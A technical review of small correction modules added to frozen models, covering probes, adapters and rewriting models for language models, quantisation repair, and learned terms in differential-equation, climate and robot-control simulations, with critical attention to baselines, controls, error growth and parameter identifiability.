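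Yilun Xu and co-authors had already proposed a measure that fits this situation, also in 2020. They fix a family of predictors and define the usable information in the states as how much the family's best prediction improves when the predictors can read the states. If error is measured by mean square and the family contains all functions, the usable information is E‖m‖² minus the part a constant correction would remove. It can be much less with a smaller family. In the earlier example where the residual is the product of two independent numbers, the states contain no usable information for a linear module, but a small MLP can use all the information in them. Usable information can also increase as a model processes its input. If a layer of the fixed model computes that product, a linear module can read it from the next state.

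The number of training examples also matters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends a 2020 method by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov that measures how few bits one can use to encode the labels given the states. In one version, a probe trained on the first examples predicts the labels of the next batch, then trains on that batch too, and repeats this until it has covered all the data. More accurate predictions reduce the number of bits. A probe that needs thousands of examples to predict well therefore uses more bits than one that needs fifty, even if both reach the same final accuracy. This is roughly what someone building a module with few training examples needs to know.

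In several recent studies, linear and nonlinear probes differed in accuracy but led to the same conclusions. The nonlinear probes were more accurate in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026). In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), a probe with two hidden layers lost accuracy in the same way as a linear one when working out an opponent's type took more steps, and the models' verbal answers also got worse. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes an exception, in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

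Lee and Kondor try to choose probes on principle. Equivalent models can have final states that differ by an invertible linear map and a shift, so their first condition is that such a change leaves the set of available probes the same. Their second is that the probes form a finite-dimensional linear space, so that no probe can be too powerful. The only sets of continuous functions that meet both conditions, apart from the zero function alone, are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, and linear probes are the case of degree one. None of these sets is universal, just as networks with polynomial activation functions are not.

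The set of fixed-width MLPs also stays the same under a linear change of coordinates, because the first layer's weights can absorb the change. The requirement that probes form a linear space excludes these MLPs, but that requirement is a choice about how to limit a probe's power. For a correction module, moderate extra power can be worthwhile. A full quadratic function of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million coefficients, so Lee and Kondor use a restricted form that multiplies two weighted sums and adds a linear part. On a task that required comparing two tokens, this form beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points in the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one.

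If the only goal is a more accurate model, it doesn't matter whether the information was explicit in the states or the module computed it. It does matter for the claim that the fixed model had already computed the answer and the module only extracted it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends comparing a probe with one trained on random representations, and the same test works for modules. If a module does equally well when it reads the states of an untrained copy of the model, the correction does not depend on what the fixed model learned.

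## How trained correction modules perform on language models

A correction module can improve a language model by storing answers in its own parameters or by changing how the model uses what it already encodes. Both reduce training error, so telling them apart requires tests on new inputs and control experiments, which many studies leave out.

### Restoring suppressed facts

Sanchez's adapter for Qwen3, described in the first section, is meant to raise the probability of true statements about China that the models rate as improbable. The test set holds 31 facts on topics such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Taiwan. Each fact has a true sentence and false alternatives, and the model passes if it gives the true sentence the highest probability. Without correction, Qwen3-8B passes 14 of the 31. It passes eight of the nine facts with neutral wording but only one of the five with provocative wording.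 Sanchez takes this as a sign that the model has the knowledge but suppresses it.

Other explanations are possible because the neutral and provocative sentences state different facts. For Tiananmen, the neutral sentence is about the government sending troops against protesters in 1989, and the provocative one is about censorship of the topic today. The model may have learned the first fact better. The test also sums the tokens' log-probabilities without dividing by length, which puts a true sentence at a disadvantage if it is longer than the alternatives.

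Sanchez trained adapters on 15 facts and tested them on the other 16, with five random splits at each of three model sizes. A linear adapter, with no activation function, served as a comparison. Its bottleneck is 96 units wide instead of 64, so that both versions have 786,432 parameters at the 8B model's width. Every adapter learned all 15 training facts, but few held-out facts followed:

| Model | Held-out facts passed, nonlinear adapter | Held-out facts passed, linear adapter |
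|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.7% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.2% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.8% | 25.0% |

Individual splits ranged from 0 to 9 passes out of 16. Across all three sizes, the nonlinear adapters passed 63 of 240 tests and the linear ones 56. Sanchez suggests that the suppression has both linear and nonlinear parts. The results are also compatible with no difference between the two kinds of adapter, since every test uses the same 31 facts from one family of models.

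It is unclear whether the adapters helped on held-out facts, because Sanchez reports two incompatible baselines. The unmodified 8B model passed 14 of 31 facts, or 45%, so it should average about 45% on random sets of 16. But Sanchez gives the unmodified model's average over the held-out sets as 6.5% for all three model sizes. That cannot be an average over five sets of 16, because 5 passes in 80 make 6.25% and 6 make 7.5%, though it does match 2 out of 31. The 8B adapters improved the model on new facts if 6.5% is right, and made it worse if 45% is right. The two figures may come from different code, since the 45% uses the model's ordinary computation, while the adapter pipeline multiplies stored hidden states by the embedding matrix. Repeating the adapter tests with the adapter's output set to zero would show which baseline to use.

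The perfect score on the training facts is weak evidence of what Qwen3 knows. Picking the true sentence out of four, 15 times, takes 30 bits of information, and the adapter's parameters hold 25 million bits. The adapter could probably learn to prefer a chosen false sentence just as easily, and training it to do so would be a control like Hewitt and Liang's random labels for probes. Success on held-out facts is better evidence, but Sanchez wrote the false alternatives to match official Chinese narratives, so an adapter could pass by making any criticism of the Chinese government more probable. Held-out pairs in which the critical sentence is the false one would test for this. Sanchez also reports no losses on ten general-knowledge facts, but the adapter was trained on those same ten.

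Sanchez builds on *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), which separates detection, where a model's hidden states encode a concept, from routing, the learned process that turns the concept into behaviour. That paper's evidence for routing is that some interventions change a model's answers while probes still detect the concept. Sanchez's adapter sits above the last layer, so by design it leaves the hidden states below unchanged. A changed answer could therefore come from better routing or from the adapter's own memory.

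Ranking ready-made sentences is also easier than writing new ones. On Qwen3-14B-Instruct, the adapter produced incoherent text when Sanchez applied it at every token position. When applied only at the position that predicts the next token, it gave coherent and less evasive answers to three questions. Sanchez judged the answers by reading them. Sanchez attributes the incoherence to altered states entering the model's cache of earlier computations, so that errors compound. That explanation doesn't fit a module placed after the last layer, because a standard transformer caches quantities from inside its layers, and the final state at one position affects only the scores for the next token. Both procedures should therefore produce the same text, which suggests that the code also differed in some other way.

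### A second model that rewrites answers

*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains a module that reads a question and the fixed model's answer, then writes a better answer. The module is a language model with 2, 7 or 13 billion parameters, so it is small only next to the largest models it corrects. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators supplied the corrected answers for training. Before learning to correct, the module learns to copy answers unchanged, so that, like an adapter initialized at zero, it starts by leaving the fixed model's output as it is.

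Ji and colleagues applied the same trained module to 11 fixed models. For the 7-billion-parameter version of the module, their abstract gives an average gain in helpfulness of 68.9%, but the results section gives 21.9%. The two figures average different tests from the same table. The larger covers empathy in dialogue (82.5%) and reasoning (55.2%), while the smaller covers two sets of safety-related questions (27.6% and 16.1%). The average of all four is 45%. On one of the safety sets, the module made Llama 2 70B 6.6% less helpful, and it lowered GPT-4's truthfulness score by 1.2%.

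A module with seven billion parameters can answer questions on its own, so these gains might depend little on the answers it corrects. The natural control is to give the module only the question. Ji and colleagues ran a similar test by fine-tuning Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, to produce the corrected answers directly. The original Alpaca with the module was 23.1% more helpful than the fine-tuned Alpaca, but only 0.4% better on harmlessness. Reading a draft therefore seems to improve helpfulness, although the module and Alpaca also started from different pretrained weights.

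*Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects an answer one sentence at a time, copying good sentences and rewriting bad ones, so that the fixed model can continue from the corrected text. This is meant to draw out more of what the fixed model knows and rely less on the module's own ability.

### Multiplying two models' probabilities

In *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the module is again a smaller language model, but it corrects the probabilities for each next token rather than a finished answer. The method multiplies the two models' probabilities for each candidate token and rescales the products to sum to 1. Suppose the fixed model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the module gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The products are 0.12, 0.21 and 0.01, which rescale to 0.35, 0.62 and 0.03. Taking logarithms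 turns the product into a sum, so the correction is again additive.

In use, the fixed model proposes a few candidate tokens and the module chooses among them, so the module can't introduce a token to which the fixed model assigns a very low probability. When the two models' predictions differ too much, the method ignores the module.

Training raises the module's probability for the desired answers and, with a weight α, lowers its probability for the fixed model's own answers. This penalty would teach the module to supply only what the fixed model lacks, but varying α from 0.00001 to 0.1 made little difference to the results. The module is therefore probably close to a small model fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

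Liu and colleagues also trained models of the module's size on their own, and the results varied by task. When GPT-4 compared summaries with human-written ones, Llama 3.1 8B won 65.7% of the time, a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model won 39.3%, and Llama 3.1 8B with a module of that size won 70.2%, so neither part alone explains the combined result. Fine-tuning all of Llama 3.1 8B gave 70.1%. In a test of helpfulness, a 3-billion-parameter model alone won 62.8%, more than the 61.5% of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B it was supposed to correct, and the combination won 64.8%.

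Adding the module raised GPT-4's length-adjusted win rate in all 16 comparisons, by between 0.4 and 6.9 points. Most of the tests used 300 examples, which gives a win rate of 65% a standard error of 2.8 points, so the consistency across comparisons is stronger evidence than any single gain. Increasing the module's size from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters raised performance by only a little over 2% on average, so capacity was not the main limit.

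The researchers also retrained Aligner at 1 and 3 billion parameters, and it made the fixed model worse in 15 of the same 16 comparisons. With one version of Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate for helpfulness fell from 68.0% to 55.3%. They attribute many of these losses to Aligner having learned, on the preference data, to correct answers that human raters had rejected, while in use it received the fixed model's own answers, which were often good. Their versions of Aligner were mostly smaller than the originals, and the researchers have a competing method.

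Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025) multiply probabilities in the same way in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, but their module is a single-layer transformer. They propose it for commercial models whose owners might release token probabilities but not weights. They train the module on the combined output while the original model stays frozen, so the module's gradients depend on what the original model already gets right. A correction that could move probability from any token to any other would need a matrix of ten billion numbers for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, so they allow only one factor per token at each step.

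Their control is the same one-layer network trained alone. The table gives scores on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts:

| Task and fixed model | Fixed model alone | Small network alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant descriptions, GPT-2 Medium | 0.025 | 0.238 | 0.186 |
| Restaurant descriptions, GPT-2 XL | 0.056 | 0.238 | 0.247 |
| Restaurant descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.323 | 0.245 | 0.369 |
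| Text from database facts, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.145 | 0.128 | 0.254 |
| Sentences from given words, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.064 | 0.075 | 0.267 |
| Adidas product descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.012 | 0.051 | 0.061 |

In the first row, the small network does better alone than with the fixed model, although the correction appears to improve the fixed model sevenfold. For the Adidas descriptions, the difference between the small network and the combination is within the variation between runs. The middle rows are the strongest evidence that a module can use what the fixed model encodes. On the sentence-writing task, the combination scores more than three times as high as either the small network or the fixed model alone.

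Adding layers to the module slightly lowered scores because the training sets were small. Initializing the module with GPT-2 Small, a pretrained model, helped a great deal. A module's success can therefore also come from what it learned in its own pretraining.

Hiranandani and colleagues' module acts on output probabilities and produces usable text, which limits Sanchez's conclusion that a correction has to act on hidden states. Sanchez inferred this from an adapter with 19 million parameters that changed Qwen3's output scores directly and produced only repetitive text. Hiranandani and colleagues' module also reads the preceding text itself, and its training sets contain many full passages.

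### Class probabilities from a few dozen examples

In *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026) show how extra capacity hurts performance when labelled data are scarce. They adapted Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B to sort texts into between 2 and 77 classes, using 32 to 2,464 examples. They measured error rate and cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. They divided the cross-entropy by that of a system that ignores the text and always reports how common each class is, so a value above 1 is worse than ignoring the text. The unadapted Llama model scored 2.24 on the 77-class task, even though it chose classes better than chance.

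LoRA gave the lowest error rates but made the model overconfident. Stopping the training early improved the probabilities but often slightly increased the error rate. Adding a single parameter removed this trade-off. The parameter multiplies all the log-probabilities, which are then rescaled, and this changes the model's confidence but never its choice of class.

The multiplier needs to be fitted on examples that LoRA did not train on. On its training examples, the model's confidence already looks right, so the best multiplier is 1, which changes nothing. Estienne's team therefore trained LoRA on 70% of the examples, fitted the multiplier on the other 30%, then retrained LoRA on all the examples and reused the multiplier. This gave the best or equal-best results on both measures across the datasets and sample sizes.

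They also corrected the original model without LoRA, using one multiplier shared by all classes and one added constant per class, or 78 parameters for the 77-class task. This correction did much better than a network that read the model's last hidden state and chose a separate multiplier for each text. On the two tasks with the most classes and with the fewest examples, it produced probabilities about as good as LoRA's. Much of the unadapted model's error came from misestimating how common each class is, which the added constants can fix. Constants alone did better than a multiplier alone, but not as well as the two together. Much of the gain thus came from adjusting scores the fixed model already computed, although LoRA made fewer classification errors at every sample size.

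### Repairing a model with rounded weights

Quantisation rounds a model's weights, and often its hidden states, to a few bits each to save memory. The residual can be computed exactly by also running the original model. Rounding a weight matrix W to W_q contributes an error of (W − W_q)h, which is linear in the hidden state h.

Mohammadi, Grenier and Zand (2026), in *Fixing Quantization with Lightweight Adapters*, place linear modules of rank 8 beside the attention layers, where a transformer combines information from different tokens. They train the modules to match the original model's outputs and hidden states and to predict the correct labels. On a question-answering benchmark, GPT-2 Small gave exactly the right answer 59.1% of the time, and an 8-bit version did so 53.6% of the time. The modules raised the 8-bit version's score to 62.0% and added 0.7 megabytes to its 124.8.

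A module that only undid the rounding should bring the model back to about 59.1%. Anything beyond that probably comes from the labels, which Mohammadi and colleagues included so that the repaired model could surpass the original. An earlier method, which fits a larger linear correction to the original model's outputs without using labels, reached 57.5%. A control that trains the same modules on the original, unrounded model is missing. If that model also improved by about three points, those points would come from ordinary fine-tuning and the rest from repair.

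The paper's largest gain was on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. 4-bit BERT scored 31.6% without the modules and 73.0% with them, against 87.8% for the original model. On the benchmark's standard validation set, a model that always answers "no" scores 31.6%, and one that always answers "yes" scores 68.4%. The rounded model was probably giving the same answer every time, so 68.4% is a better baseline for the corrected model.

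### Linear or nonlinear modules

In most recent comparisons on language models, the gap between linear and nonlinear correction modules is small, even though universal approximation requires a nonlinear activation function. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal correction at each layer as the hidden state of a fully fine-tuned model minus that of the original. In its experiments, linear modules placed after each block of layers were enough to recover the fine-tuned behaviour. Nonlinear modules performed about as well on models with 1.7 billion parameters or more.

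*NinaXander* (2026) measures the gap between two frozen models with different architectures, RWKV and Pythia, by training an adapter to translate the hidden states of one into those of the other. The nonlinear adapter explained 55.8% of the variance in one direction and 57.6% in the other, while affine maps (linear maps plus a constant) explained 48.7% and 53.5%. The best affine approximation of the adapter still missed 13.4% and 12.0% of its output, so the adapter was clearly nonlinear. A module can thus be strongly nonlinear and still explain only slightly more variance than an affine map. *NinaXander* takes the affine map's success as a sign that the two models share a representation. Fitting the same map between untrained copies of the models would show how much of the agreement comes from both models reading the same text.

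*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) reports an exception, in which a module that changes a model's behaviour lost much of its effect when the researchers retrained it as a linear map.

Linear corrections probably work so well partly because of the layers that follow them. When a module sits inside the network, the fixed layers after it apply nonlinear functions to whatever it adds, so a linear module can have a highly nonlinear effect on the output. Sanchez's adapter has no layers after it, but its training set is small enough for a linear map to fit. A nonlinear module is needed when the correction depends on a combination of features that the fixed model does not compute before or after the module.

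A linear module placed after a transformer block reads only the sum of the block's input x and its result F(x). Adila and colleagues point out that if x and F(x) lie along the same directions, the module can't rescale one without the other. The module that read only x₁ + x₂ had the same problem. Training low-rank changes to the weights along with the modules removes this restriction, and it raised accuracy by up to 3.8% over either method alone.

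### Modules too small to hold the answers

Adila and colleagues' modules came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, on average, while training 0.04% as many parameters. For a model with eight billion parameters, that is still 3.2 million, four times as many as in Sanchez's adapter, so the percentage is a poor guide to whether the module could have memorised its training set.

In *The Hidden Space of Transformer Language Adapters*, Alabi, Mosbach and colleagues (2024) studied adapters that teach a fixed language model a new language. The adapted model's predictions mostly developed in the original language, and the new one became prominent only in the last layers. The adapters also largely kept the structure of the model's hidden states instead of working in a separate part of the space. This suggests that they did not learn the new language independently of what the model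 already encoded.

The simplest module adds the same vector to the hidden state for every input. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) describes training one such vector per layer by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers instead of showing it worked solutions. On mathematics benchmarks, the vectors gave gains similar to full fine-tuning for nearly all the models and datasets tested. They fell noticeably short in a few cases, and LoRA closed those gaps. The paper interprets the results using the working assumption that a vector can only amplify features the model already has, which it does not test separately. By contrast, when Sanchez added a vector to Qwen3-4B at one layer at a time, none of 30 combinations of layer and strength corrected any of five facts, although an adapter learned all five.

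*Label-free steering* (2026) trains about 100,000 parameters of this kind without labels, rewarding agreement with the majority of the model's own answers to the same question. If the model improves, the module cannot have learned the answers from labels. However, majority voting can reinforce a mistake that the model makes most of the time.

The smallest module is the clearest evidence of where the ability comes from. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 numbers and brought an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 208 bits, which could not store the answers to more than 208 yes-or-no questions, let alone a method for solving word problems. Nearly all of the ability must already have been in the fixed model, and the module only had to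 make the model use it.

Morris and colleagues got this result only with reinforcement learning. Supervised training, in which the model imitates given solutions, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same accuracy. This is probably because rewards strengthen solutions the model already writes some of the time, whereas imitation also requires it to learn someone else's wording. The number of parameters a correction needs therefore depends on the training signal as well as the fixed model and the task.

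## When the correction is fed back into the model

When a module corrects a single answer, its error affects only that answer. In a simulator or controller, the module acts at every time step, and its output becomes part of its input at the next. Small errors can then build up, as they can when a corrected language model generates text one token at a time.

### A network inside a known equation

Scientists often know some terms of an equation but not others. In *Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning*, Rackauckas, Ma and colleagues (2021) keep the known terms and represent the rest with a network. "Universal" refers to universal approximators, which they define as a "parameterized object capable of representing any possible function in some parameter size limit". This definition is looser than the theorem, which does not cover every possible function.

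Their main example is a classical model of prey x and predators y:

dx/dt = αx − βxy
dy/dt = γxy − δy

Prey multiply at rate α, predators die at rate δ, and the xy terms describe predators eating prey and multiplying as a result. Suppose a scientist knows α and assumes that predators die at some constant rate, but doesn't know how the species interact. The model becomes

dx/dt = αx + U₁(x, y)
dy/dt = −θ₁y + U₂(x, y)

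where a network with fewer than 100 parameters computes U₁ and U₂. The data are 61 measurements of the prey and only six of the predators, with 1% noise.

Nobody measures U₁ or U₂ directly, so training has to go through the solver, the program that steps the equations forward in time. The solver simulates the populations, and training adjusts the network and θ₁ to bring the simulation closer to the measurements. Each weight w affects every step. If the solver uses simple steps of length h, so that u_{k+1} = u_k + h F(u_k, w), the derivative s_k of the state with respect to w obeys

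s_{k+1} = (1 + h ∂F/∂u) s_k + h ∂F/∂w

The last term is the weight's direct effect on this step, and the first carries forward its effect on earlier steps. For networks with many weights, working backwards from the final error gives the same gradient with less computation. Rackauckas and colleagues also cut the measurements into five stretches and simulate each one separately, so errors have less time to build up.

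After training, a search over a list of candidate terms fits a short formula to the network's output. The search kept only the xy terms, with β ≈ 0.924 and γ ≈ 0.815, compared with true values of 0.9 and 0.8. The same kind of search failed when applied directly to the data, whichever of four methods was used to fill the gaps between the predator measurements.

Recovery was less reliable over repeated training runs. Of 500 runs with 31 measurements of both species, known values of α and δ, and noise between 0.1% and 5%, two crashed, and 50.4% of the others recovered the right terms. In most of the failed runs shown, the simulated populations still matched the data closely, so a good fit is weak evidence that the network has found the right interaction.

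Kidger (2021) notes in *On Neural Differential Equations* that neural differential equations without extra variables are not universal approximators, even if the networks inside them are. In one variable, two solutions of dy/dt = U(y, t) cannot cross if U has a bounded slope in y. The solutions therefore keep their order, so the equation cannot send every starting value x to −x.

### How one-step errors grow

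Let G(x) be the true state one step after x, and F(x) the corrected model's prediction. Suppose the simulation is at z while the true system is at x, a distance e away. After one more step, the distance between them is

|F(z) − G(x)| ≤ |F(z) − F(x)| + |F(x) − G(x)| ≤ L·e + ε

Here ε is the largest one-step error on true states, and L is the largest factor by which F stretches the distance between two states. If the simulation starts without error, the distance is at most ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. After t steps it is at most

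ε(L^t − 1)/(L − 1)

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.05, the bound is about 26 after 100 steps. With L = 0.95, it stays below 0.2 however long the simulation runs. When L is above 1, a more accurate module only slightly delays the point at which the bound reaches a given size. For L = 1.05, the bound passes 1 at step 37 if ε = 0.01 and at step 81 if ε = 0.001. Each further tenfold reduction in ε adds about 47 steps.

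The module itself contributes to L. An error of 0.01 sin(100x) never exceeds 0.01 in size, but its slope reaches 1, so it can raise L by as much as 1. The classical theorem limits the size of the error but not its slope. Hornik's 1991 paper proved that networks with smooth activation functions can also approximate a function's derivatives, but training on one-step errors does not penalize errors in the derivatives.

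There is a more favourable way to split the error:

|F(z) − G(x)| ≤ |F(z) − G(z)| + |G(z) − G(x)|

Here L is the true system's stretching factor, and ε must hold at the states that the simulation visits. A small uniform error helps with this. If L = 0.95 and the module's error is at most 0.01 everywhere within 0.2 of the true path, the simulation never strays more than 0.2 from that path. However, training usually measures the error only at states in the data. The atmosphere also has L above 1, since small differences in today's weather grow. Researchers therefore judge long climate simulations by whether they stay stable and reproduce average conditions.

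The simulation can easily reach states outside the training data. Suppose the true population changes from x to x + 0.1x(1 − x) at each step, so it levels off at 1. The fixed model returns 1.1x, so the needed correction is −0.1x². A module learns this correction perfectly for x between 0 and 1, but its output is constant beyond 1. If a disturbance pushes the state to 1.01, the corrected model returns 1.1x − 0.1, and the distance from 1 grows by 10% at each step. After 100 steps the simulated population is about 139, while the true one has returned to 1. With a ReLU module that continued beyond 1 in a straight line with the slope it had at 1, the simulated population would also have returned to 1.

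### Accurate offline, unstable when coupled

Climate modellers call a test "offline" when the network runs on stored data and "online", or "coupled", when its outputs are fed into the simulation. In the two studies below, the network replaces part of a climate model instead of adding a correction to it, but the feedback works the same way.

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, coupled 90 networks to a climate model, using designs from a public competition that had drawn about 700 teams. Each network imitates a detailed cloud simulation that would otherwise run inside every grid column. Most of the networks ran stably for years, which earlier networks of this kind often had not, but offline scores were a poor predictor of which ones would be unstable. Giving the networks more inputs improved offline accuracy for every design. With them, the design with the best offline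 scores crashed within ten simulated days, while another, which had drifted badly without them, had the lowest temperature error of all. The extra inputs include the rates of change at the two previous time steps. In a coupled run, these are the network's own earlier outputs, which may explain some of the instability.

Networks that differed only in their random starting weights had almost the same offline scores, yet in one case, one of three crashed in the fourth simulated year. The designs also had nearly the same pattern of average errors, both offline and coupled. Lin and colleagues conclude that a more sophisticated network of the same general kind is unlikely to remove these errors.

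Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, measured how long coupled runs survive. Their MLP computes how water changes between vapour, cloud, rain, snow and ice in each grid cell of the climate model ICON. R² is the share of the variation in the test data that the network explains:

| Training examples | Parameters | Offline R² | Coupled run stable for |
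|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 340,248 | 0.674 | 5 days |
| 1 million | 340,248 | 0.694 | 4 months |
| 5 million | 340,248 | 0.722 | 1.3 years |
| 20 million | 340,248 | 0.742 | at least 10 years |
| 20 million | 6,712 | 0.681 | 2 months |
| 20 million | 87,504 | 0.713 | 2 years |

Sarauer and colleagues conclude that offline skill is not a good measure of stability. In their table, higher offline scores mostly go with longer runs, but raising R² from 0.674 to 0.742 lengthened the run more than 700-fold, which nobody could have predicted from the scores. The table also shows two separate causes of failure, as the model that ran for five days had too few training examples and the one that ran for two months had too few parameters.

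Hard limits on the network's output made the largest difference. Without a rule preventing negative amounts of water, simulations crashed within days. With it, they ran for several years. Adding a second rule, which keeps each rate of change within the range seen in training, extended this to ten years. The rules typically changed the output in fewer than 0.1% of grid cells per time step. A third rule, which conserved water exactly in each cell, was also stable but put clouds at the wrong heights, so the researchers dropped it. They also added examples of extreme changes to the training data, but too many of these made the coupled model unstable. The final model reproduces the observed climate about as well as the standard scheme, but has not yet reduced long-term errors.

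Another remedy is to train the network on the coupled model's own trajectories, as the European weather centre does in the second training phase of its module. Sommer, Rathi and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Approximation of the Basset force in the Maxey-Riley-Gatignol equations*. They simulated small particles in a moving fluid, where one force depends on the particle's whole past path and requires a lot of computation. They approximated this force with an MLP of 13,955 parameters, which they trained through the solver on 100 trajectories lasting 10 time units. On new trajectories of that length, the position error averaged 0.7%, compared with 59% when they left the force out.

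The simulation then ran for 60 time units. The error grew slowly until about 20 and faster after that, but at 60 it was still much smaller than without the force. Runs with the same settings differed in how well they lasted. Lengthening the training trajectories reduced the final error up to 40 time units, but beyond that the error rose again.

### Residual control in robotics

Robot engineers have long added learned corrections to fixed controllers. *Feedback error learning* did so in 1988, according to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026). Two common precautions the 2026 paper describes are to start the correction at zero, as many adapters do, and to limit its size.

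Suppose that, under the fixed controller, each step shrinks the distance between any two states by 5%, and that a capped correction can move the state by at most 0.01 per step. By the error bound, the corrected robot then never ends up more than 0.2 from where the fixed controller alone would have taken it, whatever weights training produces. The cap limits how much the correction can repair just as strictly. There is no such guarantee if the fixed controller is unstable.

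*Residual Compliant Policy* (2026) starts from a controller that has learned from a few human demonstrations and can fail in situations they did not include. The paper freezes this controller and trains a correction in simulation with the frozen controller in the loop, so the training examples are states that the combined system reaches. The correction is three numbers that shift the robot's target position, while the frozen controller still sets orientation and stiffness. Training uses reinforcement learning, so nobody has to specify the right correction for each state, and includes a penalty for pressing too hard.

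A correction that works in simulation may not suit a real robot, so *SPARR* (2026) trains the fixed controller in simulation and the correction on the physical robot. Its correction module receives the fixed controller's proposed action as input. *Residual MPC* (2025) uses an MLP to adjust a humanoid robot's walking controller, and the MLP receives the robot's state and a single number summarising the controller's plan. It learned to adjust the controller reliably without receiving the proposed action. The controller's actions depend largely on the robot's state, so the state probably provided much of the information the MLP needed.

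### Wrong parameters behind a good fit

Suppose the prey's growth rate a in the predator-prey model is also unknown. Then ax + U and (a + c)x + (U − cx) are the same function for every c. Both produce the same simulation, so measurements of the populations cannot distinguish them, and a flexible correction can completely hide a wrong parameter.

This doesn't harm predictions within the range of the data, but it matters if the scientist reports a as the real growth rate or uses the model outside that range. Suppose the true term is 1.3x, and training gives 1.8x plus a network that outputs −0.5x for x between 0 and 1. If the network's output stays at −0.5 for larger x, the model gives 17.5 at x = 10 instead of 13.

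*Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (2026) identifies broad classes of models in which the problem arises naturally, and shows that hybrid models in these classes are equivalent to models with an entirely unknown right-hand side. *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* (2025) is more encouraging, and finds that adding a network to a chemical reaction model sometimes has "remarkably little impact" on whether the data determine its parts. The network's inputs can make the difference. If U depends only on y, it cannot reproduce cx, so measuring the growth at two values of x with the same y determines a.

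Sommer and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem. Their network matched the vertical force well but got the frequency and size of the horizontal forces wrong. The horizontal forces are about a hundred times smaller and barely affect the particle's path, so the training data contained little information about them. When the researchers made the particles denser, which strengthened the horizontal effect, the network matched all three force components.

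A parameter can also absorb errors made by the solver. Silvestri, Baldo and colleagues (2023), in *An analysis of Universal Differential Equations for data-driven discovery*, studied a charging capacitor, whose voltage V follows dV/dt = (V_s − V)/τ. They fitted V_s and τ and reproduced the voltage well, but the error in τ was about six times the error in V_s. The solver explains much of this. Between measurements a time h apart, the true gap V_s − V shrinks by a factor of e^(−h/τ), whereas one simple solver step with an estimate τ' shrinks it by 1 − h/τ'. The two agree if

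τ' = h/(1 − e^(−h/τ))

With ten measurements spread evenly over 5τ, this makes τ' about 30% too large even though the voltage fits perfectly. Ten solver steps between measurements reduce the excess to about 3%. Consistent with this, Silvestri and colleagues found that the estimates improved as the number of steps increased to about ten, then levelled off.

After Sarauer and colleagues installed the network in their climate model, they retuned 15 parameters in the fixed part of the model to match observations. One of them, which controls how much surrounding air mixes into deep storm clouds, ended up at about a fifth of its value with the standard scheme. They suspect that the retuning partly compensated for the network's tendency to produce too much cloud, which would hide some of that error.

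### Choosing among equally good fits

One way to choose among the equivalent pairs is to penalise the size of the correction. This picks the pair with the smallest average of (U − cx)² over the data, which gives c = E[xU]/E[x²], where E is that average. The answer is unique, but it can be wrong. In the predator-prey example, the true interaction is −0.9xy and the populations circle around x = 2.25 and y = 1.44. If they stay close to those values, U is nearly −1.3x, so c is about −1.3. The penalty therefore gives a growth rate near 0 instead of 1.3, because a model with almost no growth and almost no correction already fits a nearly constant population. Rackauckas and colleagues penalise the network's weights instead of its output, and in their repeated runs a penalty made little difference.

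Statisticians met the same problem before neural networks became popular. In 2001 Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a method for fitting the parameters θ of a computer model to measurements. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) describes their equation, which is

measurement = model(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

The discrepancy δ is the model's systematic error and corresponds to the residual. Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over functions that describes how large and how smooth the error is likely to be. Their method infers θ and δ together. Without δ, the fit would adjust θ to compensate for the model's errors. Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed in 2014 that this leads to biased and overconfident estimates, as *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) describes.

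When the data can't separate a from δ, the prior determines how the effect is split between them. Suppose the data fix only the sum a + k at 1.5, where k is the part of δ that is proportional to x. The prior for a has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3, and the prior for k has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.4. By Bayes's rule, the posterior mean of a is 1 + 0.5 × 0.09/(0.09 + 0.16) = 1.18, with a standard deviation of 0.24. A million more measurements of the same kind would leave both numbers unchanged. The advantage over a penalty is that the posterior standard deviation shows the remaining uncertainty.

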